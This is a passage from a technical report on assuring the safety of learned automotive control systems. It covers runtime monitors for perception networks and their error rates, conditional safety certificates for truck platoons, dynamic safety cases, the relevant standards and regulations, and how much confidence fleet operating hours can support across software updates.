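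When the researchers added slight random noise to the images, the image-quality monitor caught every error but also rejected almost every good image. With moderate frosted blur, the program failed on 38.6% of images, and the image-quality and network monitors together missed more than two thirds of those failures. The researchers consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

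*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that detects road users with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The monitor summarises the network's internal activity over several frames and estimates whether the network has missed anything in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. In the test data, the network had missed something in about 15% of frames. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor had to raise false alarms on 76% of the others. At two frames a second, this is more than one false alarm every second on average. When the monitor used only one frame, the false alarm rate was 82% at the same detection rate. The paper presents the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

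*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. Its monitor compares the internal features of a detector with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a warning. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. In rain, snow and fog, the rate rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results average 34.2% across the six kinds tested.

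| Monitor and setting | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors | 52% of wrong results accepted | 39% of correct results rejected |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict setting | 5% of faulty frames | 76% of good frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, medium setting | 20% of faulty frames | 50% of good frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, lenient setting | 50% of faulty frames | 24% of good frames |
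| Zimmermann and colleagues, ordinary photographs | 15.5% of people in accepted images | 5% (setting) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, bad weather | 28.6% of people in accepted images | Same threshold, not readjusted |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. But none of these error rates is close to what ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 would require of a monitor that had to meet an ASIL C requirement by itself.

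A monitor can also correct a network's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which ended safely when the car had perfect information. With learned perception, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them. Runtime correction prevented 33 of these 45 failures. In the other 12, more than a fifth of all the scenarios, the perception errors were outside the range that the researchers had derived from their data. The safety proof was sound but assumed errors within that range, so it did not apply.

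Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that radar measures distance directly, and that a separate radar channel could check the gap without a learned camera system. This works much better for vehicles on a motorway than for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, which is probably the best reason to restrict the distance-keeping controller to motorways.

### A fallback that works in time

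Detecting a danger is only useful if the system can still respond safely. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a paper from the German electrical industry's association, describes a driverless factory vehicle that stops when it detects a person in its path. If a pipe bursts and wets the floor, the vehicle's braking distance can exceed its sensor's range. The vehicle then can't stop in time, even if it brakes as soon as it detects the person.

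The distance-keeping car has the same weakness, because its fallback relies on the same tyres and road as the main controller. A second processor protects against a failure of the first, but it doesn't help when the road is icy. Online verification handles this better than a late emergency stop, because the car begins a manoeuvre only when it has a safe way to end it. That safe ending still depends on the road's friction being within the range assumed in the model, and stopping may itself be unsafe in a tunnel or a fast lane.

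### When interventions cause harm

Unnecessary braking is a hazard too. Suppose a monitor brakes at 8 m/s² for a vehicle that isn't there, while another car follows 30 metres behind at 120 km/h. If the driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they need a 40-metre gap to avoid a collision, so they will hit the car in front. Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible, but people could still be hurt. In Pezzano and colleagues' supervised truck platoon, unwanted braking was the only malfunction that received an ASIL.

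Even rare false alarms add up in a large fleet. If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year and braked unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours, there would be 400,000 such events a year. The maker therefore needs a separate safety goal for unwanted braking, and the monitor has to meet that goal too.

ZVEI warns that frequent stops in factories also tempt workers to tamper with the protective equipment. Similarly, a driver tired of false braking can switch the function off.

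Designers can make interventions gentler. The example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* uses comfortable braking instead of an emergency stop, and *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the safe-distance rule to other patterns of braking. But halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance, so gentle braking has to start earlier, and the monitor would intervene more often.

ZVEI recommends "degraded operation" for some faults in machines with two safety channels. The machine might finish its current task or continue very slowly while the remaining channel protects people. The component that chooses between this and an immediate stop must be at least as dependable as the safety function. The distance-keeping car could respond similarly to doubtful friction by slowing down gradually and increasing the gap. Simplex designs can also reduce interventions by letting the safety controller pass information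 to the main controller, which can then avoid the boundary.

Such measures make a fixed boundary workable, but the maker still has to decide where to set it. If the maker sets it for ice, the car is safe on every road but gains almost nothing from learning that a road is dry. If the maker sets it for dry asphalt, the car can follow closely, but the monitor will act too late in the rain. A boundary that suits both roads has to change with the conditions, and the car then needs evidence at runtime that the less cautious setting is safe to use.

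## Safety certificates and safety cases evaluated during operation

Nobody can judge before a journey whether the road will be dry enough for a shorter following gap. Several research groups therefore propose dividing the safety assessment. Engineers and assessors would do most of it before release, and the car would complete it on the road by checking the conditions they left open.

### The case for runtime certification

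The computer scientist John Rushby made an early version of this proposal in *Just-in-Time Certification*. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* argues that if software partly adapts at runtime, some of the assurance should happen at runtime too.

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) keeps the assessment before release and adds to it. He argues that traditional methods now work so well that accidents seldom happen in conditions the designers anticipated. Keeping control is harder in unanticipated conditions, such as after serious structural damage to an aircraft. Software that attempts this has to adapt, so engineers cannot test in advance everything it might do.

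Rushby writes a safety argument as a theorem:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*.

If the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are true, the system *S* meets the requirement *R*. For the distance-keeping controller, *R* might be that the car never brakes too late for a queue. One assumption would be that the road allows a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and another that the radar measures distance to within a metre. Engineers establish before release that the assumptions imply the requirement. In service, software checks as many of the assumptions as it can.

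Rushby concentrates on assumptions because he expects most failures of certified software to come from violated ones. Such software nearly always meets its detailed requirements, so checking them again on board would reveal little. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the transfer pumps, and the one in better condition was in charge. It gave the right commands, but a known fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The backup systems did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. A check on the whole fuel system, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", could have helped where checking the detailed requirements would not, because those requirements were themselves at fault.

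Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, also argues that evaluating safety during operation can improve performance. Designers who do not know the operating conditions have to assume the worst. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that many of these unknowns, such as the weather, wear and a partner vehicle's abilities, can be resolved in operation. The distance-keeping car's worst-case gap is more than four times its dry-road gap, and reliable evidence gathered while driving could remove much of the difference.

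To use such evidence, the car needs a machine-readable version of the engineers' reasoning, which researchers call a model at runtime. Cheng and colleagues explain that the model and the running system stay linked, in one or both directions. With a two-way link, for example, software lowers the braking limit in the model when a sensor reports worn brakes, and the car drops back if software raises the following distance in the model.

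Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, compares how much of the safety lifecycle engineers could move on board.

| What moves to runtime | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Chooses among variants that assessors approved before release |
| Safety case | Checks whether the argument and evidence still hold, and may switch to another argument |
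| Tests and safety analyses | Produces new evidence after a change |
| Hazard analysis | Looks for new hazards and sets new safety goals |

Each row allows more adaptation than the one above, but Trapp expects authorities to be less willing to accept it. This ranking is his estimate, since nobody had practical experience of such approvals. He recommends leaving as much as possible to human experts and starting with certificates.

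### Conditional safety certificates

A conditional safety certificate (ConSert) contains several sets of guarantees, each with its own conditions, instead of the single fixed set in an ordinary certificate. Experts still check the safety argument and approve every set before release, and the system only determines which set applies during operation.

The promises are called guarantees, and engineers rank them from strongest to weakest. A guarantee specifies a service, a way it could fail, a limit on that failure and an integrity level. A demand has the same form but describes what the system needs from a partner. In Trapp's example, a tractor lets an attached machine control its acceleration. The tractor might demand that the commanded acceleration stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value, at a stated integrity level. Because both makers use the same vocabulary, software can compare the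 tractor's demand with the other machine's guarantee.

Some conditions concern facts that no partner can guarantee alone. The system has to check these itself, and the results are called runtime evidence. A program might check that an error detector is working, that the driver is alert or that a radio link is fast enough. It might also check that two speed measurements are independent. For this check, each system lists everything its measurement relies on, including services from other systems, and the check fails if the lists share an item.

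Boolean conditions connect all this to the guarantees. They use "and" and "or" to combine demands and evidence, each of which is either true or false. The evaluation then runs as follows:

1. The system checks the invariant, a condition that every variant requires.
2. It tests the condition for the strongest guarantee.
3. If that condition is false, it tries the next guarantee down, and stops at the first whose condition is true.
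4. If none is true, or the invariant is false, only a default guarantee remains.

When several systems work together, those that depend on no others evaluate their certificates first and pass the results upwards. The system at the top compares the result with what the joint task needs and accepts or rejects the cooperation. The systems repeat the evaluation whenever a partner or configuration changes, and they can also monitor evidence continuously.

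A certificate for the distance-keeping controller could use the three settings from its safety monitor:

| Rank | Guaranteed safe gap at 120 km/h | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 35 m | The car can brake at 8 m/s² or harder, and the vehicle ahead at no more than 10 |
| Middle | 42 m | The car can brake at 5 m/s² or harder, and the vehicle ahead at no more than 6 |
| Default | 158 m | None beyond the worst case assumed at release |

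If the evidence for a dry road disappears, the controller moves to the second row, or to the third if it cannot establish the wet-road values either. As with the safety monitor, a wrong friction estimate could still make the gap too short.

Certificates are more useful when the missing information is about another machine, because that machine can supply it. Schneider and colleagues describe a tractor pulling a baler, a machine that gathers and compresses hay. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering, but different companies make the two machines. The baler's maker takes responsibility for the combination and analyses hazards such as unwanted acceleration. It deals with causes inside the baler by ordinary safety engineering, and turns causes in the tractor into demands and runtime evidence.

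### Two trucks agree on a gap

In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (2020), Reich, Schneider and colleagues worked out certificates for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, which sends its speed by radio. The second truck controls its own speed and is ultimately responsible for the gap, because only it can restore a safe distance if the radio link fails. They rated a gap that is too short as an ASIL D hazard.

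| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based calculation both work |
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based calculation works |
| Leader | No safe speed information | None |
| Follower | Safe driving at a short gap | Message delay below 300 milliseconds, own speed measurement works, leader's error at most 2 km/h |
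| Follower | Safe driving at a longer gap | The same, but with a leader's error of at most 4 km/h |
| Follower | No safe platooning | None |

Let *D* mean that the delay is short enough, *F* that the follower's speed measurement works, *W* that the leader's wheel-speed measurement works and *E* that its engine-based calculation works. With ∧ for "and", the conditions for the two gaps become

short gap: *D* ∧ *F* ∧ *W* ∧ *E*

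longer gap: *D* ∧ *F* ∧ *E*.

The trucks calculate the gap itself with the RSS formula. Suppose both drive at 80 km/h. The follower responds within half a second, including the message delay, holds its speed until then and brakes at 5 m/s² or harder. The leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s². The follower needs 11.1 metres to respond and 49.4 metres to brake, or 60.5 metres in all. It can subtract the leader's braking distance, but it must not overestimate the leader's speed. With an error of up to 2 km/h, it therefore assumes that the leader is driving at 78 km/h and needs 39.1 metres to stop. The safe gap is

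60.5 − 39.1 = 21.4 metres.

Now the leader's wheel-speed measurement fails. *W* becomes false, so the leader can guarantee only that its speed error is at most 4 km/h. The follower's condition for the short gap no longer holds, but its condition for the longer gap still does. The follower recalculates using a leader speed of 76 km/h, which gives a braking distance of 37.1 metres and a safe gap of 23.4 metres. The trucks stay together, with the gap two metres longer. If the drivers had to take over completely, with the 1.8-second response that Pezzano and colleagues assumed for their expert drivers, the gap would have to be about 48 metres.

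The follower needs two seconds to add two metres if it slows down at 1 m/s², and during that time the gap is too short for the guarantee that now applies. If the leader made an emergency stop at the start of that period and its speed error was as large as the weaker guarantee allows, the follower would hit it at about 16 km/h. Engineers could try to show that the engine-based calculation stays accurate to 2 km/h for those two seconds. Otherwise the follower must always keep the extra two metres, and the stronger guarantee brings no benefit.

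The certificates are also limited to the variants the engineers chose to define. If the engine-based calculation fails while the wheel-speed measurement still works, the leader in this example has no guarantee to offer and the platoon has to separate. A 4 km/h guarantee based on the wheels alone might be reasonable, but the trucks cannot use it because the engineers did not define it.

Reich and colleagues derived the certificates from a full safety analysis, including a hazard assessment and a search for the causes of a short gap. They report no tests with trucks. Their example shows that engineers can turn an ordinary safety argument into conditions simple enough for a vehicle to evaluate, but does not show how often the strongest guarantee would be available in real traffic.

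### Safety cases linked to live data

A safety case contains the argument that a system is safe, and a certificate records the conclusions of that argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping the safety case active throughout a system's life so that people can manage safety proactively, and illustrates the idea with an example from aviation.

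A conventional safety case supports its claims with documents such as test reports. A dynamic safety case also uses rules that software applies to current data. For example, engineers might support the claim "the radar measures distance to within a metre" with a laboratory report and a rule that compares radar readings with camera estimates. If the two differ by more than a metre for half a second, the software marks the evidence as invalid. The claim then loses its support, as does every higher-level claim that depends on it. The car can increase its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the maker can investigate.

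Researchers disagree about whether a vehicle needs the whole safety argument. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) argue that guarantees are not enough for a system to conclude that it or its partner is safe. They want systems to inspect the claims and evidence behind the guarantees, but consider it unrealistic to carry out new tests and hazard analyses on board because these need people. Trapp sees potential in using safety cases at runtime, but warns that the meaning of most safety arguments is still in ordinary text, which software can hardly interpret.

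Trapp's position is more convincing for the two trucks. The follower needs the maximum error in the leader's speed, and it would gain little from a hundred-page argument it could not evaluate. A live safety case has a clearer use inside a single vehicle, because it can show the maker's engineers exactly which claim is no longer supported.

The ENTRUST method (Calinescu and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to software that changes its own configuration. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes how ENTRUST starts from a standard pattern for a safety case and fills it in with the system's requirements, written in a formal language. Model checkers, programs that search all possible behaviours of a mathematical model, then test whether the system meets those requirements. Because programs produce the evidence, the safety case can change along with the system.

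ACCESS is a method for building a system around its safety case, with software that keeps the two consistent. Wei, Foster and colleagues applied it to an underwater vehicle in which a safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot. One claim in the safety case is that this controller slows the vehicle to 0.1 m/s when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle nearby. The claim is only useful if the obstacle data are good. To support that part, the engineers analysed how often the sensor hardware fails and added a live rule that checks whether six values, including the obstacle's distance, depth and speed, are within permitted ranges. A program applied the rule every 50 milliseconds. If a value was out of range, the corresponding part of the safety case became invalid. The vehicle could use this result to decide to stop, but the result was advisory and the safety case did not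 control the vehicle.

The vehicle was not ready for operational trials, so this was tested in simulation, where it worked. The rule is weak evidence for the claim it supports. It would catch an obstacle distance far outside the sensor's range, but a sensor frozen at a plausible value would pass every check while the vehicle approached a rock. The experiment shows that engineers can connect live data to a claim, but they still need a better test of whether the data are accurate.

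In the same study, one engineer took 505 minutes to build the safety case for a power supply unit by hand, and another took 87 minutes with the ACCESS software. The manual time excludes the runtime steps because the paper documents did not support them. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, designed a framework that covers development, operation and later changes. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation, slowing down above one threshold and stopping above a higher one. They checked a model of its safety controller and showed, among other things, that the model cannot reach a state with no next step. They also wrote software that regenerates part of the safety case whenever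 an engineer changes certain requirements.

In this framework, a claim can include the name of a monitor and a minimum confidence, such as 0.95. If confidence falls below this minimum, the claim reopens and someone has to review it. The engineers added these links by hand. Building the monitors remains future work, so the study contains a detailed plan for a live safety case but no results from one in operation.

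None of these projects reports a certified product. The truck certificates are an engineering example, the underwater vehicle's live checks ran in simulation, and the nuclear robot has only the pre-release part. Simpler safety monitors are much further along, and some fighter aircraft already use one.

### Obstacles to judging safety on board

Software that decides whether a vehicle is safe can cause an accident if it is wrong. Trapp and Reich et al. both hold that such checks need the same integrity level as the hazard they guard against. For the trucks, the program that evaluates the conditions and the runtime evidence it uses both need to meet ASIL D.

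The evaluation program is the easier part because a team can test every combination of its inputs. The follower has 12 combinations, from two pieces of evidence that are each true or false and three possible guarantees from the leader, and the leader has four. Schneider and colleagues expect no great difficulty in building this kind of software to a high integrity level, but they consider it an open question whether AI models that predict risk can reach such a level. Producing the evidence can also be difficult. Estimating friction before the tyres slip, for example, takes a more complex program than checking whether a message arrived within 300 milliseconds. If the system also had to test itself after each change, assessors would first need proof that its test tools give correct results, which Trapp notes is sometimes harder than proving the safety of the system under test.

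More fundamentally, a certificate covers only conditions that its engineers foresaw. Suppose part of the leading truck's load falls onto the road. The radio link is still fast and every speed measurement still works, so the certificate still guarantees safe driving at 21.4 metres, even though the follower needs about 60 metres to stop. The engineers could add a condition for lost cargo, but only if they had thought of that hazard.

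Even a known assumption may be impossible to check. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart program was based on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to almost random data. Rushby explains that checking this assumption directly was not feasible because a system cannot always detect which of its components are faulty.

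Rushby also suggests looking for unusual behaviour. Engineers record how a program behaves during thorough testing, for example which steps follow each other, and software raises an alarm if the program later does something different. Part 7 of IEC 61508 suggests a similar comparison. Such an alarm might catch a fault that nobody foresaw, but it may only mean that the program has met a harmless situation that the tests missed. If the harmless explanation is more likely, he recommends recording the event and not intervening. The method is therefore useful for finding gaps in the tests, but a poor basis for deciding immediately to brake.

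The evidence must also arrive and be evaluated in time. Wei and colleagues found that the ACCESS development software took 0.1 seconds to evaluate a set of models with 109 elements and 4.1 seconds for one with 5,689. A car at 120 km/h travels 137 metres in 4.1 seconds. The runtime program should take less time because it rechecks only the parts with live data. The Boolean conditions in a certificate require far less computation, and some evidence, such as the independence of two sensors, needs checking only when the configuration or partners change. But faster computers cannot help when the physical evidence is late. If a car detects a wet patch only when its tyres reach it, the controller may already have chosen the wrong gap.

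Cooperation raises a further problem because one company has to rely on another's certificate. The follower's maker has not seen the tests behind the leader's 2 km/h guarantee, and the two makers might define "speed error" differently. Trapp proposes a common standard for each industry. Agricultural machinery already has one, ISOBUS, which defines how tractors and implements communicate, and engineers could add failure types and integrity levels to its definitions. A certificate can also require a check that an accredited body issued the partner's certificate. Trapp accepts that the machines cannot connect safely in this way without common standards.

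This answer is technically sound, but it does not settle who pays if an accredited certificate turns out to be wrong. Schneider and colleagues have one system lead the cooperation and carry responsibility for it while it lasts. This makes the safety analysis clearer, but manufacturers may be reluctant to let their systems lead, because they would answer for a combination that includes equipment they have never examined.

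Finally, no assessor is present when the vehicle makes its decision. Trapp considers it essential for public acceptance that people know an expert has checked the system, but sets the issue aside as social rather than technical. Supporters of conditional certificates can reply that assessors have examined every variant, and that the vehicle only selects one using rules the assessors approved.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe a related objection from the traditional view of safety cases, that if engineers have to update an argument after operation begins, it was already invalid. This has little force against a conditional certificate, because its argument covered wet roads from the start and doesn't change when the road becomes wet. The objection is more serious for a dynamic safety case. If live data show that the radar is often wrong by two metres,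 the original claim of a one-metre error was false. But this is a good reason to collect the data, because a static safety case would have left the false claim in place.

The absence of an assessor matters most when a system expands its own permissions. Software can mark a safety claim as unsupported and switch to a more cautious setting by following a rule that people approved earlier. But if it had to write a new safety argument for a braking model it had just learned, nobody would have judged whether that argument was sound.

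### What the current standards allow

IEC 61508 lists dynamic reconfiguration and the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended", which is weaker than the prohibition Trapp describes. Choosing a longer following gap probably does not count as dynamic reconfiguration anyway, although moving programs from a failed processor to a working one clearly would.

Trapp also identifies requirements that are harder to satisfy. The software architecture has to cover all interactions between hardware and software, and developers have to consider every operating mode of the system and of the systems it works with. A truck maker cannot do this for a system that another company will design in five years. A flexible adaptation would also have to meet the requirements for a modification, and meeting them today takes a lot of human work. Trapp treats switching between prepared variants more leniently,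 comparing it to configuring a system.

ISO 26262's provision for a "safety element out of context" is more helpful. It lets a supplier develop a component without knowing which car it will go into, by stating the requirements it assumes. The engineers who later install the component check whether those assumptions are true. The demands in a conditional certificate are assumptions of the same kind, but the trucks check them on the road, whereas under the standard people check them during development. Wei and colleagues developed some components of a search-and-rescue robot as safety elements out of context and found that ACCESS fitted the process well, but those components had not yet been certified.

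The standards therefore treat the possible uses differently. A carmaker that wants a certificate with three following gaps can present the gaps, the rules for choosing between them and the evidence programs as one fixed design. Assessors can examine this design before release under ISO 26262, and the main technical question will be whether the friction evidence is good enough for ASIL C. For trucks from different makers, assessors would also have to accept an automatic check of a partner they have never seen. Schneider and colleagues find that current standards give too little guidance on such cooperation because they were written when most systems were closed and had little automation. A vehicle that revised its own safety case to permit new behaviour would be even less likely to be accepted, since both standards rely on independent people to assess the argument.

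## Using data from operation as safety evidence

A car can check while driving whether its radar is working, but it cannot determine how many drivers are too slow to take over or whether its braking model is wrong on one type of asphalt. That takes data from many cars over weeks or months, which gives people time to study the data, and these people can include independent assessors.

The data are most useful if the maker treats the safety case as a set of predictions. For example, the C2 rating for the distance-keeping hazard implies that at least 90% of drivers will avoid harm when the controller brakes late, and this can be disproved using records from a million cars. A claim such as "the car is suitable for motorways" is too vague to test, so engineers have to replace it with claims they can measure.

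Assessment before release is still necessary, because engineers need good reasons to expect the predictions to hold before they let anyone rely on the car.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from the American standards organisation UL, builds this approach into the safety case. The current edition dates from March 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Braband and Schäbe examined a 2019 draft and observe that it covers what to argue but not how to argue it. They also note that, according to its preface, conformity does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

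After release, the developer follows safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The number of miles between crashes is not an indicator in this sense until someone links it to a claim and decides what number would cast doubt on that claim. Indicators can measure the vehicle's behaviour, but also the assumptions behind the safety case. The distance-keeping controller might have these four:

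| Claim | What the maker measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The braking model leaves enough room to stop on wet roads | Hard wet-road stops in which the model overestimated deceleration by more than 0.9 m/s² | 1 in 1,000 |
| Drivers supervise well enough for a C2 rating | Late braking requests after which the driver did not brake in time | 1 in 10 |
| The radar measures distance to within a metre | Disagreements with the camera of more than a metre | 1 per 10,000 hours |
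| The analysts found the important hazards | Emergency braking by the driver that no known cause explains | Any clear rise from the previous version |

An overestimate of 0.9 m/s² on a wet road would use up the car's 17-metre margin at 120 km/h. If each of a million cars makes ten hard wet-road stops a year, the fleet makes about 27,000 a day on average, and about 27 of them would exceed that error if the model were exactly at its threshold. Chance alone would hardly ever double that number to about 55, so if an update did, the maker could notice after a day or two of ordinary rain, probably before anyone had crashed because of it.

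An indicator below its threshold does not by itself show that a system is safe, because engineers choose the threshold by judgement. They still have to argue, for example, that a model causes few enough collisions if it is wrong in one hard stop per thousand.

ISO 21448 requires similar work in what it calls the operation phase. Before release, the maker has to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. Once they are in service, the maker looks for previously unidentified hazardous scenarios, weaknesses in sensors and algorithms, and changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules or the arrival of electric scooters. It then evaluates the risk and decides on a response, such as a software update or a restriction on where the function works. This goes further than the field monitoring in ISO 26262 because the maker has to look for hazards even when nothing has malfunctioned.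 However, ISO 21448 doesn't require a numerical threshold for each claim, so the two approaches complement each other.

### Legal duties after release

A draft UN regulation would turn some of this into law for self-driving cars. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Secretary-General notified the contracting parties of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

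The draft relies more on the maker's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) describes audits of the management system and continuous monitoring that let authorities assess how vehicles perform after release. Makers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also specify operating data that makers must send to approval authorities.

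The United States does not use UN type approval, but it belongs to a parallel agreement under which the UN has prepared a global technical regulation with similar content. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must still bring such a regulation into its own rules, and may report that it cannot. In October 2026 NHTSA gave the UN expert group a list of potential guidance chapters, which included the safety case and continuous safety monitoring, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

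For now, companies' main duty in the United States is to report crashes. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, they must report within five days any crash that meets certain criteria and involves an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Companies report other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

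These reports have limits as evidence. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes classify a driver-assistance system as automated driving, or the reverse. More importantly, the order does not cover dangerous events that end without a crash. Neither set of rules would cover the distance-keeping controller if it only controlled the car's speed, so its maker would monitor it under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone.

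### What a fleet's hours can support

By the formula derived earlier, *T* hours without failure support a failure rate of at most 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence. A million cars that each drive an hour a day without failure accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days, enough to support a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, the ASIL D limit for hardware.

Few makers would leave the software unchanged for that long. If the maker changes it every 90 days, each version accumulates 9 × 10⁷ hours, which supports only a failure rate of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would still meet the ASIL C hardware limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but other weaknesses in the record soon eliminate the margin.

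| Record for one version | Useful hours | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days, all driving | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 90 days, all driving | 9 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 90 days, wet roads only (a tenth of driving) | 9 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per wet hour |
| 90 days, wet roads, if the maker learns of one failure in ten | 9 × 10⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per wet hour |

The last row follows because a fleet with ten failures may then produce only one report. If a fraction *p* of failures reaches the maker, a record with no reported failures supports a rate of 3/(*pT*). Better recording can therefore strengthen the evidence as much as a fleet ten times larger.

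### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Restarting the count of operating hours at every update seems wasteful when most of the program stays the same. But pooling the hours of all versions assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have used conservative Bayesian methods to look for defensible positions between these extremes. In these methods, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

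Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply this to unchanged software in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. Suppose assessors can justify a probability *P* that a program has no dangerous fault. If it has one, they make no assumption about the failure rate λ that it causes. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of another *t* hours without failure is

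[*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*))] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−λ*t*₀)].

The assessors then choose the λ that makes this probability lowest. With *P* = 0.9 and *t* = *t*₀, the lowest value is about 97.4%, so after 90 million hours without failure, the program has at least that chance of running another 90 million without failure. The observer described earlier, who knew only the operating record, could put the chance at no more than 50%. Design-time evidence and operating data together make a much stronger case than either does alone.

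An update weakens this reasoning. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) found that even if assessors are certain the new version is better, starting from the beliefs they held about the old one is too optimistic.

A small example shows why. Assessors are 90% sure that the old version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and see a 10% chance that a serious fault raises this to 10⁻⁵. The update changes nothing in the good case. In the bad case it makes the fault rarer, so the rate falls to 10⁻⁷. The new version is therefore never worse than the old one. Now suppose a version runs for a million hours without failure:

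| Version | Chance that a faulty copy survives the run | Expected failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 22,000 | About 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| New | 9 in 10 | About 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The run almost rules out the old fault but provides very little evidence about the rarer one. An assessor who applied the old beliefs to the new version would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of almost ten.

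Operating hours from earlier versions can still count as evidence if the maker states the assumption that no update increased the failure rate. Four successive versions in 360 days accumulate 3.6 × 10⁸ hours. Under that assumption, a record with no failures supports a failure rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the latest version, with 95% confidence. If each of the three updates had a 1% chance of increasing the rate, the confidence falls to roughly 92%. If the chance is 10% each, it falls to about 65%, and the pooled record is of little use.

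The value of the old hours depends on the impact analysis and regression tests described earlier. A maker that can show an update does not affect the braking functions may keep most of its operating record for them. If it retrained the perception network, it would have trouble defending even the 10% figure.

### Cars that have all adapted differently

The calculation changes again if each of the million cars has tuned or learned its own braking model. Their pooled record can still be used to estimate the fleet's average failure rate. If they drove 9 × 10⁷ hours without failure, that average was probably below 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour over those 90 days.

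An individual owner can conclude much less. Suppose 999,000 cars have excellent models and the other 1,000 have a failure rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the supported average. In 90 days the bad cars would cause about three failures in total, with a 5% chance of none. A single car's 90 hours support only a claim that its failure rate is below one in 30 hours, a limit too high to be useful.

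The average also describes only past operation. It is a fair guide to the next 90 days if the adapter stays the same and the cars drive in similar road conditions, because the new braking models then come from the same process as the old ones. A record from a dry summer would justify little confidence in the braking models that a million cars will have learned by the first snow.

For a tuned friction value, the maker can sort the operating hours by the value in use. If the cars spent equal time at each of the 51 values between 3 and 8 m/s², every value would have about 1.8 million hours per software version, enough to support a failure rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Values that the cars seldom use, including those for ice, would have fewer hours.

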